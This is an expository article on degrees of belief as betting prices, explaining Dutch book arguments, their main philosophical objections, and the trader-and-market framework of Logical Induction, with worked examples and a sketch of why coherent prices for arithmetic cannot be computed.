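# Beliefs as prices: how traders test a reasoner's degrees of belief

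## Sentences, shares and prices

A degree of belief, or credence, is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how confident a reasoner is that a sentence is true. Someone who expects rain this week but is not sure might believe "it will rain this week" to degree 0.7. Philosophers and mathematicians have long tied such numbers to betting, on the view that a person with that degree of belief should pay up to 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains. If someone can make a sure profit by trading at the prices set by a reasoner's beliefs, something is wrong with the beliefs, and the profitable trades help to locate the fault. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, in works published in 1931 and 1937, used this idea to defend the ordinary laws of probability. Their test is whether there is a Dutch book, a finite set of trades at the reasoner's own prices on which the reasoner loses in every possible case.

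The idea also applies to mathematics. Chance plays no part in whether some enormous number is prime, but a person who has not done the calculation can still be more or less confident of the answer, and can become more confident just by thinking. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, built a theory of this kind of confidence out of prices and trades in *Logical Induction* (2016). Most of their vocabulary comes from the stock exchange, but they use several of the words in a narrower sense than newspapers do.

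### From confidence to prices

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes three meanings of "probability": how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim, how confident an agent is, and how strongly a physical system, such as a radium atom, tends to behave in some way. The prices in this theory express the agent's confidence. For example, a mathematician who believes a conjecture to degree 0.9 does not think that it comes out true nine times in ten.

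The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* connects degrees of belief to prices through a unit bet, which pays £1 if a proposition is true and nothing otherwise. Suppose your degree of belief in rain is 0.8. The expected payout of a unit bet on rain is then 0.8 × £1, or 80 pence. If the bet costs 70 pence, your expected gain is 10 pence. At 80 pence the expected gain is zero, and at 90 pence you expect to lose 10 pence. The most you would pay is therefore 80 pence, which is your degree of belief multiplied by £1. An observer who does not know your degree of belief can infer it from the highest price you would pay.

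This assumes that you value money in proportion to its amount. Many people don't, and someone who turns down a favourable bet may just dislike risk. This is less of a problem for a hypothetical reasoner, because the theorist can stipulate that its degrees of belief are its prices. Dutch book arguments also start by linking degrees of belief to prices. In the version presented by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, an agent with degree of belief *q* in a claim finds a bet for or against the claim acceptable at the corresponding odds.

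In the theory of Garrabrant and his co-authors, the unit bet is a share of a sentence, a security that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Suppose a share of φ (the Greek letter phi, often used for an arbitrary sentence) costs 75 cents. The buyer gains 25 cents if φ is true and loses 75 cents if it is false.

A trader can bet against a sentence by selling a share of it, even without owning one beforehand. At a price of 75 cents, the seller of a share of φ receives 75 cents now and owes $1 if φ is true. The seller therefore gains 75 cents if φ is false and loses 25 cents if φ is true.

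The reasoner must both buy and sell shares at the listed price. Without this rule the prices would reveal very little, because a reasoner that only had to sell could price every share at $1 and never lose money, and one that only had to buy could price every share at zero. When the same price applies to both, the reasoner loses money on errors in either direction, since traders buy the shares it has priced too low and sell it the ones it has priced too high. The theory doesn't let the reasoner protect itself as a human dealer would, by quoting a lower price for buying than for selling or by declining to quote at all. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the same theory, explains that each price therefore represents both the reasoner's credence and which bets it counts as desirable.

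### One reasoner's price list

In the theory, a single reasoner writes down a list of prices, and the list is its state of belief. The traders are rules for buying and selling that a theorist tests against the list to see whether any of them makes money, which is a way of keeping score. A trader trades at the day's price, however many shares it orders. In a real prediction market, by contrast, people trade contracts on events such as elections or the weather. The price there pools the opinions of a crowd and moves with supply and demand, so a large purchase pushes it up.

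A *market* here is a computable sequence of price lists, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, one for each day. Each list gives every sentence of some formal language a price from 0 to 1. Each price is a fraction of whole numbers, so a program can write it exactly. "Computable" means that a single program, given the day's number and a sentence, can work out the price in a finite time. The days only number the lists and can be any length. The equation Pₙ(φ) = 0.75 means that on day *n* a share of φ costs 75 cents, or equally that the reasoner believes φ to degree 0.75.

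The definition of a market does not require the prices to be sensible. A reasoner that prices every sentence at $1 every day, including contradictions, meets it. Calling the prices "probabilities" is justified only if traders cannot exploit them, which has not yet been shown at this stage.

There are infinitely many sentences, but a reasoner can write down only finitely many prices in a day. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use the term *belief state* for a price list on which all but finitely many sentences have price 0. They suggest picturing a spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. On day *n* the reasoner fills in column *n*, revising its earlier prices and adding prices for more sentences. An empty cell counts as a price of 0, so the reasoner must give free shares of that sentence to anyone who asks, even though it has never considered the sentence.

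The reasoner writes everything out, column by column, because what it has already concluded differs from what it could work out. Most people know that "1+1 is even" and "1+1+1+1 is even" are true. If the row of ones is too long to take in at a glance, anyone who can count can settle whether the sum is even, but they don't know until they have counted. A theory that assumed reasoners know every consequence of what they know would lose this difference. The spreadsheet preserves it because the column for day 5 holds what the reasoner believes on day 5. If the reasoner finishes the count on day 6, the new price goes into the next column.

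A reasoner can also use shortcuts to fill in the columns. If she notices that such a sentence is true exactly when the number of ones is even, she can program a computer to fill in as many of those cells each day as time permits. Evidence short of proof can change a price too. Someone who proves a bound on the gaps between prime numbers might raise her price for the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2.

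### Theorems that arrive over time

The theory uses a *deductive process* to decide which shares in mathematical sentences pay, much as looking outside settles a bet on rain. A deductive process is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on, in which each set contains all the sentences of the one before. Dₙ is usually read as everything that mathematicians have proved by day *n*. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the process to a community that submits machine-checked proofs to an official database from which nothing is removed.

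Their standard example uses Peano arithmetic, a list of axioms for the natural numbers. The axioms fix how addition and multiplication behave and include a principle of induction: if a property holds for the first number, and passes from each number to the next, it holds for all of them. Let Dₙ be the set of theorems of Peano arithmetic that have a proof of at most *n* characters. These sets meet each part of the definition. There are only finitely many strings of at most *n* characters, so Dₙ is finite. A program can check each string in turn to see whether it is a valid proof, so the sequence is computable. Any proof that fits into *n* characters also fits into *n* + 1, so each set contains the one before it. A theorem whose shortest proof has a million characters first appears on day one million.

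The reasoner sees this process, but it can put a high price on a sentence long before the proof arrives. The theory is mainly about when the reasoner can do this well.

Until the proof arrives, the reasoner faces a range of possibilities, which the theory represents as worlds. A *world* assigns true or false to every sentence of the language. Philosophers normally use the word only for consistent assignments, but here a world may contain contradictions. The theory allows this because contradictions can take work to find, so a reasoner with limited time cannot tell at once which assignments are consistent.

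Some worlds are easy to rule out, however. A *plausible world* on day *n* makes every sentence in Dₙ true and follows the usual rules for "and", "or" and "not". For example, "φ and ψ" is true in it exactly when φ and ψ both are, and "not φ" is true exactly when φ is false. A reasoner can check both conditions mechanically for any finite set of sentences by going through the combinations of true and false in a truth table. It has no comparable way to check whether a world is consistent with Peano arithmetic as a whole.

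The first condition covers only "and", "or" and "not", so it does not enforce the rules for "every" and "some" or the rules of arithmetic. On an early day, a plausible world can make "every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes" true and "8 is the sum of two primes" false, because no theorem has yet connected the general sentence to the instance. It can even make "1+1=2" false if the proof is too long to appear by that day. Theorems have to supply these connections, so Garrabrant and colleagues require the deductive process to include the logical axioms that govern "every" and "some".

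Each new theorem removes the worlds that make it false, so the set of plausible worlds shrinks or stays the same from one day to the next. In the Peano example, the process eventually eliminates every world inconsistent with the axioms, and no others. If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, it always remains true in some plausible worlds and false in others.

### The value of a portfolio

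That last fact makes trouble for the simplest way of keeping accounts, in which the seller of a share pays out $1 if and when the deductive process lists the sentence. A share of a sentence that the axioms leave open would never pay, nor would its owner ever learn that it was worthless. The theory gets round this by valuing a portfolio in one world at a time. In a given world a share of a true sentence counts as $1 and a share of a false one as nothing. A share that the trader has sold counts as minus $1 or as nothing. Add the cash that the trader has taken in, subtract what it has paid out, and the total is the portfolio's value in that world. In symbols, a portfolio with cash *c* (negative if the trader has spent money) and with *a*₁ shares of φ₁, *a*₂ shares of φ₂ and so on (negative for shares sold) has in a world W the value

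*c* + *a*₁W(φ₁) + *a*₂W(φ₂) + …

where W(φ) is 1 if φ is true in W and 0 if it is false.

Garrabrant and colleagues give an example with three sentences. One is "1+1=2", which the reasoner has priced at 90 cents. Another is "1+1≠2", at 5 cents. The third is Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. It was unproved when they wrote in 2016, and the reasoner in the example has priced it at 98 cents. A trader with a basic grasp of arithmetic, and some doubt about the reasoner's confidence in the conjecture, places this order:

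| Sentence | Price | Order | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1+1=2 | 90 cents | buy 4 shares | −$3.60 |
| 1+1≠2 | 5 cents | sell 3 shares | +$0.15 |
| Goldbach's conjecture | 98 cents | sell 1 share | +$0.98 |

The order costs $3.60 − $0.15 − $0.98 = $2.47. At the reasoner's own prices, the portfolio has a net value of exactly zero, because the shares are worth what the trader paid for them. This holds for every trade in every market, so a trader can profit only if the truth differs from the prices.

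In a world where 1+1=2 and Goldbach's conjecture is true, the four shares the trader bought are worth $4. It owes nothing on the three arithmetic shares it sold and $1 on the conjecture, which leaves $3, a gain of 53 cents over the net $2.47 it paid. If the conjecture is false, the trader doesn't owe that $1 and gains $1.53. In both cases it makes 55 cents on the arithmetic sentences, 10 cents on each share bought and 5 on each share sold. The rest comes from the bet against Goldbach, which loses 2 cents if the conjecture is true and wins 98 if it is false.

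Those figures assume that 1+1=2, and on an early day, before the deductive process has listed that theorem, some plausible worlds make it false. Since "1+1≠2" is just the denial of "1+1=2", those worlds make it true. The full range is then wider:

| 1+1=2 | Goldbach's conjecture | Value of the shares | Value after the $2.47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | $3 | +$0.53 |
| true | false | $4 | +$1.53 |
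| false | true | −$4 | −$6.47 |
| false | false | −$3 | −$5.47 |

So before the proof, the trader seems to be risking $6.47 to win at most $1.53. Once "1+1=2" appears among the theorems, the two lower rows drop out, and the trader is at least 53 cents ahead in every world that remains plausible, even though its portfolio has not changed. The reasoner on the other side of the trade has lost at least 53 cents, whether or not Goldbach's conjecture is true.

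## The Dutch book test for a single list of prices

The trader in the last example had to wait for a proof before its profit was certain. Some price lists give a trader a sure profit straight away, because the reasoner's prices are inconsistent with each other and a trader can find the inconsistency using only logic.

Such a set of trades is a Dutch book. R. Sherman Lehman wrote in 1955 that bookmakers used the term for a book that loses money whatever happens. Alan Hájek's survey of these arguments mentions a story that the term goes back to canny Dutch merchants of the 17th century, but he considers this speculative. He also points out that the roles are the wrong way round. At a racetrack the bookmaker posts the odds and the public chooses the bets, whereas here the reasoner posts the odds and the trader chooses the bets.

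### Two worked books

Suppose a reasoner prices "it will rain this week" at 60 cents and "it will not rain this week" at 50 cents. A trader sells the reasoner one share of each and collects $1.10. Exactly one of the sentences is true, so the trader pays out $1 and keeps 10 cents whether or not it rains. If the two prices had added up to 90 cents, the trader would have bought both shares and again made 10 cents. The reasoner avoids a guaranteed loss only if the two prices add up to $1.

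The other book needs three sentences. Adams, Baker and Clark are standing for an office that only one of them can win. The reasoner prices "Adams will win" at 30 cents, "Baker will win" at 30 cents, and "Adams or Baker will win" at 70 cents. A trader sells the reasoner one share of "Adams or Baker will win" and buys one share of each of the other two. The trader takes in 70 cents and spends 60, so it has 10 cents before the vote.

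| Winner | Trader collects | Trader pays | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | $1 | $1 | 10 cents |
| Baker | $1 | $1 | 10 cents |
| Clark | nothing | nothing | 10 cents |

The trader doesn't need to know anything about the weather or the candidates. As Hájek puts it, even a bumbling idiot or a kindly benefactor could stumble on the right trades. Someone who already knows who will win an election can take money from almost anyone, but that isn't a Dutch book, because the same trades would have lost money if the election had gone the other way.

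Both lists break the laws of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states them as three rules: no sentence has a probability below 0; a tautology, such as "it will rain or it won't", has probability 1; and if two sentences can't both be true, the probability that either is true is the sum of their probabilities. The election prices break the addition rule, since 30 plus 30 is not 70. The rain prices break it too, unless the reasoner values "it will rain or it won't" at $1.10, which breaks the rule for tautologies.

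### What Ramsey and de Finetti claimed

Ramsey wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926, and it was published in 1931, after his death. He derived degrees of belief from a person's preferences among options, and claimed that the laws of probability are laws of consistency, which extend formal logic to beliefs that are less than certain. Someone who broke them, he wrote, would choose differently depending on "the precise form in which the options were offered him", which he thought absurd. He added only afterwards that a cunning bettor could make a book against such a person. He also claimed that no book could be made against someone who obeyed the laws, but Hájek notes that there is no record of him proving it.

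De Finetti reached the same idea independently and gave betting a larger part in it. In his 1937 work, translated as "Foresight: Its Logical Laws, Its Subjective Sources", he identified a degree of belief with a betting quotient, which is the amount a bettor forfeits if the sentence is false, divided by the total stake. For a share that pays $1, this is the price. He called degrees of belief coherent if nobody could make a Dutch book against them. Because he defined coherence only in terms of bets, it takes a theorem to connect it to the laws of probability, which don't involve bets.

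### The theorem and its proof

Suppose a finite list of sentences φ₁, …, φₖ has prices p₁, …, pₖ. Each consistent world makes every sentence on the list true or false, which gives a list of ones for the true sentences and zeros for the false ones. There may be infinitely many worlds, but they give at most 2ᵏ different lists. A weighted average of these lists assigns each list a weight of zero or more, with the weights adding up to 1, and uses those weights to average the entries for each sentence.

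The theorem is that no Dutch book exists exactly when the price list is a weighted average of the lists that consistent worlds supply.

In the election, the list is (1, 0, 1) if Adams wins, (0, 1, 1) if Baker wins and (0, 0, 0) if Clark wins. Weighting these lists by 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 and adding them gives prices of 30, 30 and 60 cents. If the reasoner keeps its prices for Adams and Baker, 60 cents is the only safe price for "Adams or Baker will win".

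For finitely many sentences, prices are a weighted average exactly when they obey the laws of probability. If they are a weighted average, the weights can be treated as the probabilities of the different cases, and the price of a sentence is the total weight of the cases that make it true. These prices are never negative. A tautology is true in every case, so its price is 1. No case makes two incompatible sentences both true, so the price of "one or the other" is the sum of their prices. Conversely, if a reasoner's probabilities obey the laws, the probabilities of the cases serve as the weights.

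To prove that such prices are safe, suppose a trader holds aᵢ shares of each sentence φᵢ, with a negative number for shares it has sold. Its gain in a world W is

G(W) = a₁(W(φ₁) − p₁) + … + aₖ(W(φₖ) − pₖ).

If each price pᵢ is the weighted average of the values W(φᵢ), then the differences W(φᵢ) − pᵢ average to zero for every sentence, so the trader's gain does too. A gain that averages to zero can't be positive in every world, so there is no Dutch book. This half is the converse Dutch book theorem, which John Kemeny and Lehman proved independently in 1955.

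The other half starts from a price list that isn't a weighted average of worlds and constructs the winning trades. Picture each list of *k* numbers as a point in a space with *k* dimensions. The weighted averages form a solid shape with flat sides and with worlds at its corners, and the price list p lies outside it. Let q be the point of the shape nearest to p, and let *d* be the distance between them. The trader's order is

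aᵢ = qᵢ − pᵢ.

It buys the sentences that cost less than they would at q and sells the ones that cost more.

Now take any world, and let w be its list. Every point on the straight line from q to w belongs to the shape, so none of them is closer to p than q is. At a fraction *t* of the way along the line, the squared distance from p is

*d*² + 2*t*S + *t*²D²,

where S is the sum of the terms aᵢ(wᵢ − qᵢ) and D is the distance from q to w. If S were negative, this would drop below *d*² for a small enough *t*, which is impossible. So S is at least zero. The trader's gain in the world is the sum of the terms aᵢ(wᵢ − pᵢ), which splits into S and the sum of the terms aᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ). That last sum is exactly *d*². The trader therefore gains at least *d*² in every consistent world.

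Geometrically, a flat surface called a separating hyperplane has the price list on one side and all the worlds on the other. The numbers a₁, …, aₖ set the direction the surface faces, and they are also the numbers of shares to trade.

The construction recovers both of the books above. The nearest coherent prices to 60 and 50 cents for rain and no rain are 55 and 45, so the order is to sell a twentieth of a share of each. Multiplying the order by 20 has the trader sell one whole share of each, for a sure profit of 10 cents. In the election, the nearest coherent prices are 33⅓, 33⅓ and 66⅔ cents, which are the prices of a reasoner who thinks the three candidates are equally likely to win. The order is to buy a thirtieth of a share on each of Adams and Baker, and sell a thirtieth of a share on "Adams or Baker". Multiplying by 30 gives the order in the table.

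The reasoner has to trade any quantity at the listed price, so a trader can multiply an order as many times as it likes. Selling a million shares of each of the rain sentences makes a sure $100,000. Hájek describes a two-player game based on a proposal of de Finetti's. The first player announces the prices, and the second then chooses how much to bet on each sentence and in which direction. The first player receives the best result that any outcome allows, but still loses if the prices break the laws of probability. If the prices obey those laws, the first player's result is never worse than zero, and the second player can hold it to zero by not betting.

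The proof uses only the fact that the worlds supply finitely many lists, so it works for whatever set of worlds a theorist counts as possible, provided that "sure loss" means a loss in every world in that set. The theorem fails if "sure loss" is defined over a different set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "if *b* has property F, then something has property F". This isn't a tautology of the logic of "and", "or" and "not", so a reasoner can price it below $1 and still satisfy the law for tautologies, yet anyone who bets against it is bound to lose. Extending the law to all truths of logic still leaves out sentences like "nothing is both red and green all over", which must be true although logic alone doesn't guarantee it.

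### Losing without a chance of winning

A Dutch book requires a loss in every case. A milder fault is to accept trades on which the reasoner might lose or break even but can't gain. Suppose the reasoner prices "this coin will not land on its edge" at $1. A trader sells the reasoner a share for $1 and pays the $1 back unless the coin lands on its edge. The trader can't lose, but will almost always only break even.

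The reasoner's prices here obey the laws of probability, since they are a weighted average, but one that gives no weight to the cases where the coin lands on its edge. Hájek calls such a set of bets a semi-Dutch book, and traces the argument that a reasoner should not be open to one back to Abner Shimony in 1955. To avoid them, a reasoner has to give some weight to every possible case. The averaging proof then also rules out semi-Dutch books, because if the trader's gains average to zero and every case has some weight, a gain in one case must come with a loss in another.

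This requirement is strict because it forbids certainty about anything that could conceivably be false. Under the usual rule for learning, someone who sees rain through the window becomes certain that it is raining, although it might not have been. Hájek remarks that an omniscient God would be open to semi-Dutch books and none the worse for it. A reasoner who leaves unconsidered sentences at a price of 0 is also open to them. The ordinary Dutch book test requires only that a reasoner avoid certain loss.

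### From the theorem to a rule of reason

The theorem is undisputed mathematics, but the philosophical argument built on it is about how people ought to think and needs more premises. The version below is based on Hájek's and includes the converse theorem.

1. Your degrees of belief are the prices at which you are willing to buy and sell.
2. If those prices break the laws of probability, there is a Dutch book against them, and if they obey the laws there is none.
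3. If there is a Dutch book against your prices, you are open to a loss whatever happens.
4. If you are open to such a loss, you are irrational.

The conclusion is that it is irrational for your degrees of belief to break the laws of probability, a view that philosophers call probabilism.

The argument fails without the converse theorem, which is easy to overlook. If every possible list of prices were open to a Dutch book, obeying the laws would offer no protection. Hájek compares this to warning people that they will eventually die if they break some rule, when the same is true of people who keep it. Philosophers have since used arguments of this kind for other rules, and each argument needs its own converse. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013), for example, covers an argument for the rule that a person should defer to objective chances when she sets her degrees of belief.

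### Declining to bet, and needing the bus fare

An obvious reply to the argument is that nobody has to bet. A person with faulty degrees of belief can turn down every offer, or may never get one. Hájek gives the example of a trip to Venice. You can die a painful death in Venice only if you go there, but that possibility alone is hardly a reason to stay at home.

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter answered in 1976 by imagining a person who must post prices and let an opponent choose the size and direction of every bet. They argued that if bad prices are irrational in that situation, they are irrational everywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two difficulties. First, the opponent might choose the direction that benefits the person posting the prices, or might miss the winning trades because finding them takes very complicated logic. Second, the best prices to post under such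 pressure need not match what the person believes.

The reasoner in Garrabrant and his co-authors' theory must trade with anyone who asks, so it is always in Jackson and Pargetter's position, and the objection that nobody has to bet doesn't arise. Another way to avoid the objection is to drop the willing bettor. In *A Betting Interpretation for Probabilities and Dempster-Shafer Degrees of Belief*, Shafer (2018) describes a reading of probability that he credits to the mathematician Jean Ville. On this reading, to endorse some probabilities is to judge that no strategy for betting at those prices will multiply the money it risks by a large factor, a judgement that makes sense even if nobody offers the bets.

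Another difficulty is that people don't value money in proportion to its amount. Someone who needs $1 for the bus home might sensibly gamble at terrible odds for a chance of getting it. A natural fix is to set the stakes in utility, a measure of how much the person values each outcome. But the usual way of defining utility is to prove that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if she had both utilities and probabilities. Hájek observes that this proof is already an argument for probabilism, which makes the Dutch book argument unnecessary.

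Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, avoids this by starting with "simple agents", who value only money and value every dollar equally. He argues that a simple agent's beliefs are defective if they sanction a set of bets as fair when that set is certain to lose money. He then extends this conclusion to everyone else.

### Fair one at a time

The election book requires three trades, and the argument assumes that if each trade is acceptable on its own, all three together are too. Philosophers call this the package principle. Frederic Schick objected to it in 1986, and Patrick Maher in 1993.

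Bets can interfere with each other in several ways. Suppose neither of two prizes would cover a bus ticket, but together they would. The pair of bets is then worth much more to you than the sum of what each is worth alone. Making one bet can also change how confident you are of winning another. In Hájek's example, he is confident that Labour will win the next election and that his wife is in a good mood, but she hates him betting on politics, so if he bets on Labour he becomes less confident about her mood. Wolfgang Schwarz imagines someone who has already made a large bet that she won't buy any more bets today. She may have good reason to refuse every other bet, however confident she is of winning it.

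Restricting Dutch books to bets that don't interfere doesn't help, because a person might break the laws of probability only in her beliefs about matters where bets do interfere. No Dutch book of the permitted kind would then exist against her, so the theorem would be false.

Schwarz also raises a version of the objection that applies even when the bets don't affect each other. A person who cares about her total winnings, and not just about the trade in front of her, can see that the three election trades together lose 10 cents, and she can refuse.

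She can refuse the trades and keep her money, but she has still put two values on the same debt. If she sells a share on Adams and a share on Baker, she will owe $1 if either of them wins. She values that debt at 70 cents when she prices "Adams or Baker will win", yet she would take it on for 60 cents by selling the two shares separately. A defender of Schick's objection can reply that she never agreed to value the pair of shares at the sum of their prices. The argument can't show that she must, because it assumes the package principle.

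In the theory of markets, the principle holds by definition, because a portfolio's value in a world is a simple sum, but it becomes doubtful when there are infinitely many trades. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne illustrated this in 2004 with a story about Eve, who may take as many pieces as she likes of an apple that Satan has cut into infinitely many. She wants more apple, but above all she wants to stay in the Garden, and she is expelled if she takes infinitely many pieces. Each extra piece leaves her better off, whatever else she takes, but she is expelled if she takes them all. They concluded that a perfectly rational person can be open to an infinite Dutch book. The books that Kemeny and Lehman considered contain only finitely many bets.

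### Sure gains

The reasoner could make the 10 cents itself by selling both rain shares to a trader, for 60 and 50 cents. In general, reversing every trade in a Dutch book turns a sure loss into a sure gain. Hájek used this to build a parallel argument, which he called the "Czech Book Argument": if your prices break the laws of probability, there is a good book for you, a set of trades at your prices on which you are sure to gain. If your prices obey the laws, there is no good book, so you ought to break them. The conclusion is absurd, but the reasoning looks just like that of the Dutch book argument.

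His repair, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, is to assume that people should accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. This removes the symmetry between sure gains and sure losses. Suppose you have coherent degrees of belief of 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, and someone offers you both shares at 40 cents each. You should buy both, and you are sure to make 20 cents. So people who obey the laws of probability can have sure gains too. But a coherent person expects at least to break even on each bet she accepts, so she can't expect to lose overall. If the bets were certain to lose money, she would have to expect a loss, so only someone who breaks the laws can accept a set of bets like that.

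With the repair, only incoherent people are open to a sure loss, but the argument still can't show that an incoherent person will lose money, since she may happen to meet a generous trader. This doesn't matter in the market theory, because the traders choose which side of a bet to take.

### Separate prices for buying and selling

A reasoner that could buy at one price and sell at a higher one could avoid sure losses without obeying the laws of probability. Suppose it will pay up to 50 cents for a share of rain and sell one for 60, and will pay up to 40 cents for a share of no rain and sell one for 50. A trader who buys both shares spends $1.10 and gets $1 back. A trader who sells both collects 90 cents and owes $1. No combination of trades makes a sure profit, even though the buying prices add up to 90 cents and the selling prices to $1.10, instead of the $1 that the laws of probability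 require.

C. A. B. Smith showed in 1961 that such pairs of prices can avoid sure loss while breaking the laws, so obeying the laws is only one way to be safe. In 1991 Peter Walley gave Dutch book arguments for weaker rules that such prices should obey. The safest policy is to buy only at zero and sell only at $1. Hájek points out that nobody could ever profit from someone with these prices, but they also reveal nothing about what she believes.

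The Dutch book argument assumes, without showing, that a person must have a single price for each sentence. Someone with no settled opinion about rain can reasonably object to this assumption.

### The loss as a symptom

Several of these objections treat the argument as financial advice, which Christensen thought missed the point. He wrote in 1991 that if the "Bayesian Thought Police" tortured everyone who broke the laws of probability, breaking them would be foolish, but the torture wouldn't show that anything was wrong with the beliefs themselves.

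A rational person can face a sure loss. Many philosophers hold that water could not have been anything other than H₂O, so a bet that it is something else is bound to lose. But before chemists discovered water's composition, a sensible person could not have been certain of it. A sure loss can also be better than a risky bet. Hájek would rather lose a penny for sure than run a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars.

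Ramsey's text suggests a better reading, which Brian Skyrms and Brad Armendt have defended. On this reading, the lost money only illustrates a fault the reasoner already had, which is valuing the same thing differently depending on how it is described. Armendt calls this "divided-mind inconsistency". In the election, a share of "Adams or Baker will win" pays the same as one share on Adams plus one on Baker, whoever wins, but the reasoner values the single share at 70 cents and the pair at 60 cents. In the rain example, the two shares together always pay a dollar, but the reasoner values them at $1.10.

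This answers the objection that nobody has to bet, since a person who never bets can still have inconsistent valuations. It also shows that the test checks only whether prices agree with each other. A reasoner standing in a downpour who prices "it is raining" at 1 cent and "it is not raining" at 99 cents passes it.

Christensen agreed that the loss is only a symptom, but he wanted to locate the fault in the person's beliefs, not in what she would pay. *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* opens by comparing two people. One believes P and disbelieves "P or Q", which is plainly illogical. The other is more confident of P than of "P or Q", and Christensen suggests that she goes wrong in much the same way. Her mistake doesn't seem to be about money, so he writes of beliefs that sanction certain bets as fair, whether or not the person would ever take them. Susan Vineberg replied that "sanction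 as fair" is too vague, and that making it precise brings preferences back in.

A harder problem for this reading is deciding what counts as the same thing, since two different sentences can be true in exactly the same worlds. Hájek asks whether a reasoner that prices them differently has contradicted itself or only failed to notice that they are equivalent. Anyone can notice the equivalence for "Adams or Baker will win", but for two long formulas of arithmetic, it may take a proof that nobody has found yet.

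## Why a reasoner with limited proofs fails the test

Garrabrant and colleagues use the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" to show how much the laws of probability require of a reasoner. Someone who hasn't computed the digit has no reason to favour any of the ten candidates, so 10 cents seems a sensible price for a share. If she prices all ten sentences, from "it is a 0" to "it is a 9", at 10 cents each, the prices add up to $1, and comparing them with each other reveals no fault.

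But the digit, unlike the winner of an election, could not have been different. A computer can find it in a finite number of steps, and Peano arithmetic proves the result, so the sentence is either true in every consistent world or false in every consistent world. A weighted average of ones is 1 and a weighted average of zeros is 0, so those are the only coherent prices. If the digit is a 7, a trader who has computed it buys a share for 10 cents and makes 90 cents. If it isn't, the trader sells a share and keeps the 10 cents. Either trade makes a profit in every consistent world, so it is a Dutch book by itself.

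The laws of probability lead to the same conclusion, because they require a sentence to be at least as probable as any sentence that implies it. If the digit is a 7, then "1+1=2" implies that it is, since any sentence implies that truth of arithmetic given the axioms. So a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as she is that 1+1=2. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

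The same argument applies beyond π. Coherence requires a reasoner to be certain of every logical consequence of what she already accepts, a requirement philosophers call *logical omniscience*. Leonard Savage complained in 1967 that a person who had to bet on a remote digit of π would need to compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967) starts from this complaint. In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), Garber finds it absurd that the theory allows a person not to know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds but counts her as irrational if she doesn't know the smallest prime number above one million.

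### No program computes coherent prices

With enough time, the reasoner can compute the 87,653rd digit and the one after it. But no amount of work will give her coherent prices for every sentence of arithmetic, because no program can compute them.

To see why, suppose some program could. Its prices would be $1 for every sentence Peano arithmetic proves and $0 for every sentence it refutes. A second program, R, could then run the first one and output "yes" if the price is above 50 cents and "no" otherwise. R would output "yes" for every provable sentence and "no" for every refutable one. Its output for the remaining sentences doesn't matter.

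Kurt Gödel showed how to construct sentences of arithmetic that refer to themselves. Let δ be a sentence that means "R outputs 'no' for δ". R always finishes, so Peano arithmetic can prove R's output for δ with a proof that traces the computation step by step. If the output is "no", then Peano arithmetic proves δ, so the output should have been "yes". If the output is "yes", then Peano arithmetic refutes δ, so the output should have been "no". Both cases are contradictory, so neither R nor the program that computes the prices can exist.

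Allowing approximate prices doesn't help. If a program could compute each coherent price to within 10 cents, it would price provable sentences at 90 cents or more and refutable ones at 10 cents or less, so R could still distinguish them.

A market consists of computable price lists, so there is a Dutch book against it every day. The book is simple when a reasoner writes down finitely many prices and leaves the rest at zero. Infinitely many theorems then have a price of zero, and a trader who finds a proof of one of them can take a free share that is certain to be worth $1.

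### Prices that exist only in the limit

If no program can compute coherent prices, it might still be possible to define them precisely. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) investigates how far this is possible. It starts with two conditions that the philosopher Hilary Putnam set for a theory of inductive reasoning: its language should be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, and its probabilities should be accessible to a reasoner. At a minimum, the paper takes the second condition to require that a formula of arithmetic define the probabilities. This requirement is weak because a formula can express "there is no proof of this sentence", which no program can check in general.

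Two common assumptions rule out even this much. One is a fixed domain, in which every world contains exactly the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The axioms of Peano arithmetic also allow worlds with extra numbers larger than all the ordinary ones. The other assumption is the Gaifman condition, which the logician Haim Gaifman introduced in 1964. It requires that, as *n* grows, the probability that at least one of the first *n* numbers has a property approach the probability that some number has it. Mercier and colleagues prove that a fixed domain and the basic laws of probability together imply the Gaifman condition.

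Goldbach's conjecture shows how much the Gaifman condition requires. Suppose the conjecture is true. Then for each even number above 2, Peano arithmetic can prove that it is the sum of two primes, by adding the right pair. A coherent reasoner therefore gives probability 0 to "there is a counterexample among the first *n* even numbers", however large *n* is. The Gaifman condition then requires "there is a counterexample" to have probability 0 too, so the conjecture must have probability 1, even if the axioms can't prove it.

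Mercier and colleagues show that a reasoner who is certain of the theorems of Peano arithmetic and satisfies the Gaifman condition must give probability 1 to every arithmetical truth and 0 to every falsehood. A formula that defined her probabilities would then define truth in arithmetic, and Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can do that.

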